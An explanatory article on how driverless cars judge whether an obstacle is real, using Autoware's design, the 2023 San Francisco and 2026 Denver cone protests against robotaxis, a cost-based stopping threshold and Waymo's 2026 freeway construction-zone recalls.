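# Making self-driving cars discount false and misleading obstacles

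## How a driverless car decides that something is in its way

A driverless car's software uses sensor readings to build a model of the car's surroundings, and the car stops when the model shows something in its path. During the San Francisco protests that Fortune (2023) covered, activists put traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis (taxis with no driver). KQED reported that a car with a cone on its hood did not move until someone removed it. Can a car learn to discount an obstacle like that without also ignoring real ones?

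A driverless car's decision to stop can come from more than one part of its software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the classical design as a chain of modules. The first is the perception stack, which turns sensor readings into a list of objects and occupied space around the car. It classifies the objects and estimates where they are and how fast they move. The prediction module then forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The planner chooses between driving on, steering round, slowing and stopping, and works out a trajectory for the car. The control module turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

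Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation, is the easiest to follow stage by stage, because companies keep most of their production code private. Commercial systems will differ from it in many details, but the order of the stages is much the same. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, describes one modular architecture that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share.

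### One cone, from laser pulse to brakes

A camera records a traffic cone some way ahead in the lane as a patch of orange pixels, which show its colour and outline but don't directly measure its distance. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, records the cone as a few points in space. All the points from one scan make up a point cloud. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same division, with lidar used for geometry and cameras for meaning, such as what a sign says or what colour a light is. It adds radar for measuring speed and for detecting objects through rain, fog and dust.

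Most lidar points come from the road surface. Autoware filters those out first and treats the rest as obstacle points. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives construction cones as its example of a static obstacle that the car must avoid. At this stage, the software has determined only that the cone's points aren't ground and hasn't yet recognised the cone.

The detector is a learned model that finds and names objects in images or point clouds. Autoware's default lidar detector, a neural network called CenterPoint, divides the space around the car into blocks 0.32 m across, out to about 77 m on each side. It outputs boxes, each with a class and a score, and drops any box that scores below 0.35. Autoware lists cones and vegetation among the things that 3D detectors detect poorly. For cones, this is not very surprising, since a cone's base is about as wide as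 a single block.

Clustering, a cruder method, catches some of what the detector drops. It groups neighbouring obstacle points into lumps and gives each lump a shape. Autoware's *Perception component design* says this "detects objects without labels". If the setup includes cameras, a second detector draws boxes on the image, and a lump that falls inside a box takes that box's class. This is a simple form of sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and radar readings into one account of the scene. With lidar alone, which is the default, the system may well pass the cone on as an unlabelled lump.

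The tracker then links detections from one moment to the next. It takes up to twelve streams of detections, matches each new detection to an object it is already tracking or starts a new track, estimates speeds, and publishes the result ten times a second. It doesn't give all streams equal weight. For example, a detection from clustering can start a new track, but the tracker ignores its size and orientation. If one detector misses the cone for a moment, the tracker keeps the track. This is a sensible way to handle flickering detections, but it also preserves tracks of objects that were never there.

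At the end of this branch, the cone is an entry in a list. According to Autoware's *Perception*, each entry has a position, a shape, a velocity, a probability that the object exists, class probabilities and one or more predicted paths. None of the twelve classes is specifically for cones. The nearest fits are HAZARD and UNKNOWN, and UNKNOWN is a valid classification.

Alongside the list, the perception stack keeps an occupancy grid, a map of the car's surroundings divided into cells, each with a probability that an obstacle fills it. The stack marks cells that the sensors can't see as unknown. It usually fills the grid by accumulating evidence. A laser return from inside a cell raises the odds that the cell is full, and a beam that passes through lowers them. Suppose each return multiplies the odds by four. A cell that starts at even odds reaches 4 to 1 after one return and 16 to 1 after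 two, a probability of about 94%. The cone appears as a small patch of cells that are almost certainly full, with a narrow strip of unknown cells behind it.

All of this goes to the planner, which decides what the car does. That decision can be mechanical, as a rule from Apollo, another open-source driving system, shows. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the code in simplified form. It starts from the two edges of the lane, moves an edge inward past any static obstacle on that side, adds a safety buffer of 0.4 m, and compares the remaining width with the width of the car, 2.11 m. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a cone that reaches 0.9 m in from the right-hand edge leaves 2.2 m, so the car can pass. If the cone reaches 10 cm further in, only 2.1 m remains and the code treats the lane as blocked.

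If the car needs to stop, the planner adds a stop point to the trajectory, and the control system applies the brakes to follow it. Autoware has a module for this that looks for obstacles within a set sideways distance of the planned path (unknown objects have a separate margin) and places the stop point a fixed distance before the nearest one. If an obstacle disappears from the list, the module continues to treat it as present for a set time. It also keeps the stop point still when the obstacle's measured position wobbles, because otherwise the car would creep forward. The module cancels the stop if it would require braking beyond a set limit. For emergencies, Autoware has a separate braking function that takes obstacles directly from the point cloud and checks them for collision with the car's predicted path.

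In Autoware, the detectors are trained neural networks. The default ground filter, the clustering, the tracker and the stopping rules are ordinary programs. So is the default predictor, which extends the paths of objects along the lanes of a map. Planning is in transition. In 2022, Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental and industry planners as programmed. Autoware's *Planning component design*, written for version 2.0, still has a rule-based planner as the default but offers a learned one as a replacement. The same Autoware validator checks trajectories from either planner before they reach the controls.

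### Occupied space without a name

In a stack like this one, retraining the detector to report the cone on the hood as a "harmless cone", or not to report it, may not get the car moving.

The list of objects is only one of the planner's inputs. Autoware's *Obstacle Stop Planner* inserts a stop point when a static point cloud lies on the trajectory, even if the points have no class. A cone that loses its label can therefore still trigger a stop, because its points remain on the path. Autoware's *Surround Obstacle Checker*, which watches the area right around the vehicle, reads the raw obstacle points as well as the named objects, and the emergency braking function also works from points. Developers were still extending this use of points around August 2025, when they added speed estimates for point clouds to the stopping module, according to the change log hosted by ROS Index.

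This design makes sense because a detector can identify only the kinds of object it was trained on, and an unfamiliar object, such as a refrigerator in the road, can be just as dangerous to hit. For this reason, Autoware's reference design has no step that deletes obstacle points merely because no detector could identify them. Autoware does have an optional check that deletes any detected object without obstacle points to support it, which removes some false detections.

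Ignoring some physical returns is already ordinary engineering in driverless cars. Autoware's list of things to leave out of its obstacle points includes grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags, even though they reflect laser pulses well enough, and one of its filters removes the clusters that raindrops cause. But the discounting has to cover every route by which sensor data can reach the brakes, and the detector is on only one of them.

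### What end-to-end training changes

A known weakness of the chain above is that engineers tune each module for its own score, and a better detection score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. End-to-end training is meant to fix this by combining the modules into one large network, or several joined networks. Training then passes the error in the final driving behaviour back through all the modules and adjusts them together.

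People use the term "end-to-end" loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls it "overloaded" and argues that many systems described this way keep plenty of internal structure. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls these systems "modular end-to-end" and describes them as keeping perception, prediction and planning while optimising all three under a shared objective. In an interview that Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* draws on, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo likewise says that end-to-end is a way of training, which can be used on a network with modules.

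Waymo's system is of this mixed kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower one that reasons about unusual scenes from camera images, and a decoder that uses both to generate trajectories. Training signals run through the whole system, but it still produces explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), with networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure systems of this kind could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. That may be right, but Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim, and Axios points out that the standards it wants from the industry favour its head start.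 Understanding AI suggests that the real differences are smaller than either side admits, and notes that Wayve's diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system".

A network that learns from whole scenes could in principle learn the difference between a cone on the hood and a cone on the road, which no margin in a stopping rule can express. But a pure end-to-end network has no list of detected objects for an engineer to check, so it is harder to tell whether training it to ignore cones on hoods has also made it ignore cones at roadworks. Where a separate layer checks the trajectory, as at Waymo, that layer may still reject the network's path because of an obstacle the network has learned to discount, depending on what the check treats as solid.

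### Errors, attackers and tests

A false stop is a stop for an obstacle that is absent or that a careful driver would pass. Wan and colleagues cite video of a Waymo car that stood for more than ten minutes at cones that weren't blocking the road, even though the display inside showed its surroundings correctly. They suspect the planner was at fault but say they can't be certain. The opposite error is a missed obstacle, where the car drives on when a real obstacle or closure requires a response, such as when it rolls into a coned-off lane. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, raising the detector's cut-off from 0.35 reduces false detections but also makes the detector miss more faint objects.

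Either error can happen by accident or be caused deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a learned model get it wrong, often in ways a person wouldn't notice, such as a cone with a printed pattern that makes a detector report empty road. How hard one is to produce depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can see inside the system, and could use a copy of the detector to calculate which pattern lowers its score the most. An attacker with black-box access can only try inputs and observe the results, for example by setting out boxes at the roadside and noting which cars stop. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs around it, is the hardest to plan for. If a car disregards anything that only its cameras report, this attacker builds something that lidar reports as well.

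A driverless car's model can be fooled without the car stopping. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) separate model-level attacks, which produce a wrong output, from system-level attacks, which make the vehicle itself misbehave. They started with 9,748 papers, filtered them by venue and relevance, followed up references, and based the taxonomy on the remaining 21.

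Zhang and colleagues show why the gap matters, using a phantom, an obstacle that the car reports where nothing stands. Theirs is a ghost vehicle made of false lidar returns. Forcing the car to brake hard by placing the ghost less than 5 m in front of it remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. They judge a more distant ghost that moves and persists to be more practical. The tracker accepts this ghost as an object, the prediction module forecasts that its path will cross the car's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. This is expert reasoning from published attacks, without a measured success rate, and it assumes a modular system because the review excludes end-to-end driving. Still, a test that scored only the detector would rank the threats from these two ghosts in the wrong order.

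The test has to include the whole car to catch that. In an open-loop test, the software runs on recorded data, and its decisions don't change the recording. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what it senses next, so the test measures the driving outcome. For example, a simulated car that brakes for a phantom obstacle sees the road again at a lower speed and from a different spot, then either drives on or stays where it is.

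## Working out what is false about a misleading obstacle

A closed-loop test can show that a car stopped for no good reason. To fix the stop, an engineer also has to know which part of the car's model was wrong, because "something is in the way" combines several claims. In Autoware's object list, for example, an object's existence, position or class can be wrong while the other two are right. The list has no field for whether the object is a good reason for the car to stay where it is.

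That gives four questions to ask about a suspicious obstacle:

1. Is anything there?
2. Is it where it seems to be?
3. Is it what it seems to be?
4. Does it mean what it seems to mean?

If nothing is there, the other questions don't apply. But an object can exist, be exactly where the car detects it, be labeled correctly and still mislead the car.

### Phantoms and disguised objects

A phantom is an obstacle that does not exist. In the ghost-vehicle attack that Zhang and colleagues analysed, false lidar returns make the car detect a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. Because the fault is in the readings, engineers can address it by testing whether the returns behave like those from a solid object and whether any other sensor detects something at the same spot. If the checks work, the car can drive on without any loss.

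A mirror can produce a slightly different phantom by bouncing laser pulses to one side, so that the lidar records real objects there as if they stood behind the mirror. An accidental knock to a sensor can also make objects appear in the wrong place. If the knock turns the sensor by one degree, an object 50 m away appears nearly 0.9 m to the side of its true position, which is enough to make a parked car seem to be in the lane. The remedy is to recalibrate the sensor, compare its distances with another sensor's, or check whether the object keeps its place on the road as the car moves. Deleting the object would be a mistake, because it exists and might be in the way at its true position.

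A disguised object is a real object that someone has shaped or marked so that the detector misses or misidentifies it, as researchers have done with a traffic cone. The car gets the object's identity wrong. One remedy is to train the detector on such objects. Another is to let the car brake for an object without identifying it, as Autoware does by using raw obstacle points.

The typical danger with a disguised object is that the car will miss it, whereas a phantom makes the car stop unnecessarily, so engineers can't fix both problems by moving a single detection threshold.

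### Decoys

A decoy is a real object that someone placed to make the car stop or give way, and that the car detects correctly. The clearest example is a ring of cones around a robotaxi, which would leave the car stuck even if its perception were flawless.

Cones at roadworks mean that someone with the authority to close that piece of road has done so. That message is false for the cones around the robotaxi, because nobody with that authority has closed the road there. The remedy therefore lies in how the car interprets the scene and what it does next, which may include getting a person to come and move the cones.

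People sometimes call a car in this position "spoofed". The word fits the ghost vehicle, where an attacker forges a signal and the sensor accepts it. With the ring of cones, every signal is genuine, and the only thing anyone may have faked is a road crew's authority. Pranksters can fool human drivers in the same way by setting cones across a street, and nobody would blame the drivers' eyesight. Using "spoofed" for the cones does some harm because it suggests that a better sensor or a better-trained detector would solve the problem.

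The cone on the hood is harder to classify. It is a real cone, but the perception stack may measure its distance quite accurately and still treat it as standing on the road just beyond the bumper. The car is then wrong about the cone's position in the sense that matters for driving, because the cone will travel with the car. If the stack does place the cone on the hood, it is wrong only about what the cone means. Creeping forward would distinguish the two cases, since only a cone on the road would get closer, but the car won't move because of the cone.

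It isn't clear that a robotaxi is making a false stop when it stays stopped with a cone on its hood, because a careful driver wouldn't set off either. She'd get out and remove the cone, and she'd move a ring of cones rather than drive over them. By this standard the robotaxi is right to stop, but it can't end the stop by itself.

| | Is anything there? | Is it where it seems to be? | Is it what it seems to be? | Does it mean what it seems to mean? | Where the remedy lies |
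|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | No, or not at that place | No | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Checks on sensor readings |
| Disguised object | Yes | Usually | No | No, it looks harmless or absent | Detector training, other sensors, braking for unnamed objects |
| Cone on the hood | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | No | Telling the car's own body from the road, then the response |
| Ring of cones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reading the scene, then the response |

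### The San Francisco protests of 2023

The best-known decoys came from Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of anti-car activists in San Francisco. In 2023 its members put cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis to protest against the city's use as a testing ground. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group launched a "Week of Cone" in July, before California's utilities regulator decided whether both companies could operate around the clock. In its video, the group told people to make sure the car was empty first. The regulator later voted 3–1 in the companies' favour.

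KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reported "dozens" of conings over a few months. In the one it described, two masked people ran up to a car in the street and set a cone on its hood. The car's side lights began flashing orange, and it stayed where it was.

Dozens of stops is a small number for these fleets. At the time, Waymo had about 100 cars out at once, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night. Even 60 conings in three months would be fewer than one a day across both companies. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet, which is plausible, but it also warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion for residents. One stopped car can inconvenience a whole street without visibly affecting the fleet's figures.

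Ziwen Wan told NPR, in a story KQED published, that programmers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and that the car may then fail to drive normally even when it's safe. He had studied open-source software, not Waymo's or Cruise's cars. Excessive caution can't fully explain those fleets' failures, because it wouldn't make cars drive through yellow emergency tape or over fire hoses. That happened in some of the 55 incidents San Francisco's police and fire departments counted in the six months before the story, in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations.

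### Blocked sensors or a blocked path

Two common explanations for why cones stop these cars are that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking no-go zones and that the cones obstruct the cars' cameras. Tangermann (2026) gives both in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, but attributes neither to Waymo. These are different faults, and a fix for one would do little for the other.

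If the cone on the hood blocks a sensor, the car has lost part of its view rather than misjudged an obstacle. The space behind the cone becomes unknown in its occupancy grid, so stopping is correct, as it would be for a human driver with a sheet over half the windscreen. Training on pictures of cones wouldn't restore the view. The car would need other sensors that cover the same area, or someone to clear the obstruction.

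Now suppose the sensors can see well enough around the cone but register a solid object directly ahead. The planner, or a separate safety check, finds the path blocked and keeps the car stopped. Autoware's check on the area right around the vehicle could do this from raw points, without recognising the cone. More sensors wouldn't help, since they would also detect the object. The software would have to represent the cone as resting on the car, and someone would have to decide what the car may do with a cone on it.

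Both explanations could be true. Or the companies might have programmed their cars to stay still whenever someone touches the vehicle or leaves something on it, to avoid hurting that person. This is a guess, but the press reports don't rule it out. The companies' own logs could probably show which explanations are right, because a blocked sensor leaves a gap in the data, while an obstacle appears as occupied cells at a constant distance from the car.

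Waymo responded to the protest but explained very little. *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023) quotes a statement in which the company called "this understanding of how AVs operate" incorrect and described the conings as vandalism, but didn't identify the error. The group's instructions, as Stumpf quotes them, called only for a cone and an empty car and included no theory about sensors. Waymo may have meant that the activists were wrong about why the cars stop. If it meant that cones don't stop them, that's hard to reconcile with the stationary car in NPR's account.

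Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when reporters asked why a cone disables their cars. In these reports, neither company disclosed which sensor or software module triggers the stop, or whether the car recognises the cone as a cone. So outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the San Francisco cars misperceived the cones.

A later San Francisco case comes closer to being a clear example of a blocked sensor. In 2025, prosecutors charged a man with vandalism and alleged, among other things, that he jumped onto a Waymo's hood and placed a cone on its sensors, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. But a car with a man on its hood has good reason to stay still whatever its sensors can see, so the case doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

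### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver in September 2026. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reported that by late November, a Waymo investigator had told police of "approximately 30 recorded incidents" in which the same man put cones in front of the company's cars and threw eggs at them. The man, whom police hadn't publicly identified, would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, take cones from his trunk and place them around the Waymo. Sometimes he drove away and left it boxed in.

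The count comes from Waymo, and the number of incidents in which cones held a car may be lower. Stumpf writes in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man sometimes threw the eggs without getting out of the Corolla, so he can't have set out cones those times. Accounts differ on where the cones went. Jalopnik reports that they were around the vehicle, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work* reports that they were in its path. A car with cones only in front might be able to back out, but a car inside a closed ring can't leave without touching one.

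The Corolla is also a decoy, and it is what first stops the Waymo. It is a real car standing in the road, so a Waymo that discounted it would hit it. The cones matter most after the Corolla leaves, when they may be the only thing keeping the Waymo stopped.

At least one attack happened with a rider aboard. Attack of the Fanboy, summarising the New York Times, reported that a passenger on his way to the Union Station neighbourhood filmed the attacker from inside the car. The passenger said he was "more shocked than scared" and didn't think the attacker had noticed him. Safe Street Rebel, by contrast, had told people to check that the car was empty.

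Waymo's investigators referred seven of the incidents to police and sought criminal charges. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, decided that charges weren't appropriate and called it a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, said that without damage, the office didn't believe a crime had taken place. But Jablow later told Denverite, as quoted by Tangermann, that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way "to make this behavior stop". On 3 December, Stumpf reported that officials were still looking into whether the man's actions were a crime they could prosecute.

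The prosecutors' argument depended on damage, so the cost matters, but the reports give different figures. Jalopnik and Tangermann both give about $2,000 for the incidents so far. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, gives about $800 per incident for cleaning, and up to $2,000 with downtime and labour. Thirty incidents at $800 each would cost $24,000, twelve times the other total. HeadTopics is the weaker source and may have garbled the figures. It also reports that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks the losses probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief.

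The law is a possible remedy for a decoy, since the person who placed it created the falsehood. But a legal test based on damage works better for eggs than for cones, because a cone that only blocks a car leaves nothing to clean or repair, even if the car is stuck in the street for an hour.

The car could not have worked out from the Denver cones alone that they didn't mark a closure. If a prankster's cone and a road crew's cone are the same model, at the same distance and in the same light, the camera records the same pixels and the lidar records much the same points. A detector that uses only those readings has to give both cones the same label, however much training it has had. But there was no trench or work crew, and a man had just taken the cones out of a Corolla. Waymo's cameras may well have captured all of this, since Stumpf reports that police have photos and video of the man. In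 principle a system could learn to use such evidence, but it would have to learn about whole scenes and sequences of events.

It would also have to keep obeying ordinary cones, which Waymo's cars already had trouble doing. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported in August 2026 that a Waymo had got stuck in the middle of Colfax Avenue among cones and lane closures. Two months earlier, Waymo had recalled around 3,800 vehicles after several drove into freeway construction zones. A car that learned from the eggings to discount cones in general would be more likely to repeat the freeway error.

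## Setting how much evidence is needed to ignore an obstacle

How much evidence a car should have before it ignores an obstacle depends on how bad missing a real obstacle would be compared with stopping for a false one, and the amount can be worked out with a short calculation.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real and matters, meaning that a careful driver would stop for it. Anything solid in the car's path, such as a parked car, matters regardless of who put it there. For a cone, "driving on" means going through the gap the cone seems to close, not over the cone.

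The calculation needs two costs:

- C_stop is the cost of a false stop. It includes the delay, the traffic stuck behind the car and the chance that another driver runs into it.
- C_hit is the cost of a missed obstacle, over and above what a stop would have cost. For a cone at roadworks, this is mostly the average harm from driving among workers and machinery. The price of the cone hardly counts.

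If the car stops, it has made a mistake only if the obstacle is false, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_stop. The expected cost of driving on is p × C_hit. Stopping is cheaper when p × C_hit is greater than (1 − p) × C_stop, which rearranges to:

stop when p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

If a missed obstacle is, for example, 999 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the obstacle matters. The car should stop even if the chance is only 1 in 500, and should drive on only if the obstacle is at least 99.9% likely to be false.

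Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold. If a missed obstacle is 99 times as costly as a false stop, the threshold is 1%, and if it is 9,999 times as costly, the threshold is 0.01%. Reasonable people could disagree about the ratio by a factor of ten or more, since C_hit includes a value for injuries. But engineers have to choose a ratio, because every cut-off implies one. If the scores from Autoware's lidar detector were values of p, for example, its cut-off of 0.35 would be right only if a missed obstacle cost about 1.9 times as much as a false stop, which nobody would defend. The cut-off is workable because the score isn't p and other parts of the system can also trigger braking.

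For the rule to work, p also has to be calibrated. Of the obstacles the software gives a probability of 0.001, about one in a thousand should turn out to matter. A network's raw scores often aren't calibrated, and checking calibration at such small probabilities takes a lot of data.

### Rare decoys and false alarms

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognise decoy cones, and it flags 95% of decoys and only 1% of genuine cones. Suppose also that 1 cone in 10,000 is a decoy. These figures are illustrative, and the classifier is probably better than anyone could build from pictures of cones alone. Among a million cones, the results would be:

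| | Flagged as decoy | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine cones | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier flags 10,094 cones, of which only 95 are decoys, so p, the probability that a flagged cone is genuine, is still about 0.99, nearly a thousand times the threshold. A fleet that drove past every flagged cone would avoid 95 false stops but ignore 9,999 genuine cones. If a false stop counts as 1 unit of harm and ignoring a genuine cone counts as 999, the fleet would prevent 95 units of harm and cause nearly ten million.

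The problem is the base rate, the share of cones that are decoys before considering the evidence. Genuine cones are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber 95% of the decoys.

How much evidence is needed to ignore a cone depends on the starting odds that it is a decoy, which here are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 95 times as likely for a decoy as for a genuine cone, so it multiplies those odds by 95. Reaching 99.9% confidence that the cone is a decoy requires odds of 999 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the starting odds by 999 × 9,999, or about ten million.

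A single classifier that still caught 95% of decoys would have to flag fewer than one genuine cone in ten million to provide that much evidence. Four checks as good as the first would also be enough, since 95 to the fourth power is about 81 million, but only if they were independent. Four images from one camera aren't independent, because a genuine cone that is faded and leaning will look odd in all of them. Adding lidar wouldn't help much either, because it would also detect a decoy cone as a cone.

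A more promising approach is to set the starting odds by context. Suppose that half of the cones that people take out of private cars and set down in front of a robotaxi, as in Denver, are decoys. To ignore one, the car would then need evidence of only 999 to 1, about a ten-thousandth of what it would need if 1 in 10,000 were decoys. A long line of cones on a freeway at night, with signs before it, would be far less likely than 1 in 10,000 to be a decoy, so the car would need even more evidence to ignore it.

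The ten-million figure also doesn't apply to phantoms. False lidar returns may be much more common than decoy cones, and a second sensor can provide strong evidence that a patch of road is empty.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Under the rule, the car either stops or ignores the obstacle, but it can also slow down and look again. Suppose slowing costs 0.1 and always reveals whether the obstacle matters in time for the car to stop. With the same costs of 1 and 999, slowing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.0001 and 0.9. The car should therefore start to slow at a tenth of the probability at which the two-choice rule would make it stop, and it should stop without looking again only when p is above about 0.9. Real second looks are imperfect, so slowing would be best over a narrower range.

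Slowing down also gives the car more distance in which to examine the obstacle before it must brake. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. At a moderate deceleration of 3 m/s², a car needs about 140 m to stop from 65 mph and about 35 m from half that speed. If the car does hit something, the lower speed reduces the energy of the impact.

But slowing is useful only if the car then acts on what it learns. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that on faster roads its car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

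C_stop also depends on where the car is and how long it waits. On a quiet street, waiting a few seconds does almost no harm. If C_stop is 0.01, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, so the car should stop at the slightest doubt and use the time to gather evidence. C_stop then rises as traffic builds up behind the car.

On a freeway, a stopped car is a dangerous obstacle. If that raises C_stop from 1 to 100 and C_hit stays at 999, the threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.09, and the car would drive on despite a 1 in 12 chance that the obstacle matters. But C_hit rises on a freeway too. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said that collisions there "are higher severity", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. If C_stop and C_hit both rise a hundredfold, the threshold returns to 0.001. A developer who raised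 C_stop for freeways but kept the city-street figure for C_hit would produce a car that drove on far too readily.

The example treats the base rate and the classifier's accuracy as fixed, but attackers can change both, and this is the hardest omission to repair. Suppose cars learned to discount cones that someone had taken out of a private car. Pranksters who noticed would make their cones look more official, and the classifier might then flag 20% of decoys instead of 95%. A flag would then multiply the odds that a cone is a decoy by 20 rather than 95. An attacker who wanted a crash would make a real hazard resemble whatever the cars ignored. Even without an attacker, a driver who breaks down and sets out cones from her own trunk would fit the pattern, so the cars would discount a warning she needs them to obey.

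Past data can't show how people will behave once the cars have changed. As a partial solution, the car could change its behaviour only a little at first when it suspects a decoy, such as by creeping forward instead of standing still, so that a mistake does less harm.

### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo's cars have had serious trouble with the opposite error, missing real obstacles. The company began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes on freeways, where a missed obstacle is most dangerous.

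NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the agency, gives the most detailed account of the spring incidents. One car entered a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more such events happened there on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

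CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. Slade said there were construction signs and lights, and that the car "sped up".

In the filing, Waymo blames faulty recognition, wrong priorities or both, depending on the incident. For the Phoenix entries, it says that the cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them. For the Bay Area entries, it says that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. Waymo also uses "and/or" in its description of the overall defect. It gave this explanation in the version it sent NHTSA on 17 June and kept it in the amended version of 2 July. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to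 Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives no cause.

In the stopping rule, a failure of recognition means that p, the probability the car gave to the lane being closed, was too low. A failure of priorities means that the costs were wrong, and better recognition wouldn't fix that. Suppose a car estimates a 3% chance of hitting debris in its own lane, at a cost of 999. The expected cost of staying in the lane is about 30. If the software sets the cost of entering a closed lane at only 10, the car will swerve between the cones even if it is certain that the lane is closed. Engineers would have to raise the 10, but if they raised it too far, the car would hit real debris to avoid crossing a line of cones.

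Nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo had trained its cars to distrust cones. The Phoenix cars missed signs, and the Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones but ranked another hazard above them. The incidents are evidence that getting p and the costs right on a freeway is hard, even without a decoy classifier.

Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. The company improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority over other hazards. Detecting that it may be in a construction zone is now enough to make the car slow down. Other changes were meant to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Advance notice of a closure could be especially valuable, because the car would start with p close to 1 before detecting any cones.

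All the cars that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. Both could be right if Waymo started with limited driving and opened rides to the public later.

Despite the fix, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its other markets but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless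 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The DMV's statement about the order doesn't specify whether the cars failed to recognize construction zones or recognized them but put other priorities first. As quoted by CBS News, the agency objects to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, the latest of which came after Waymo had taken corrective action. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and a car could detect them but still fail to respond properly.

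On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo's public explanation, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, refers to "unusual circumstances" but gives no technical cause.

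That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The June remedy may still have reduced how often the cars entered closed lanes per mile, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by the autumn it had more cars and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. Nobody outside the company can calculate the error rate without the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

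The incidents also came in clusters. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in the Bay Area on one day, and three did so near Burlingame. Cars that share software make the same errors, so a wrong p at one closure can send every passing car into it until someone intervenes. The stopping rule doesn't account for this because it covers only one decision by one car.

None of the 24 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo's statement on the November recall and, for the spring, Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. This is weak evidence that C_hit is small, because if each entry independently had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 24.

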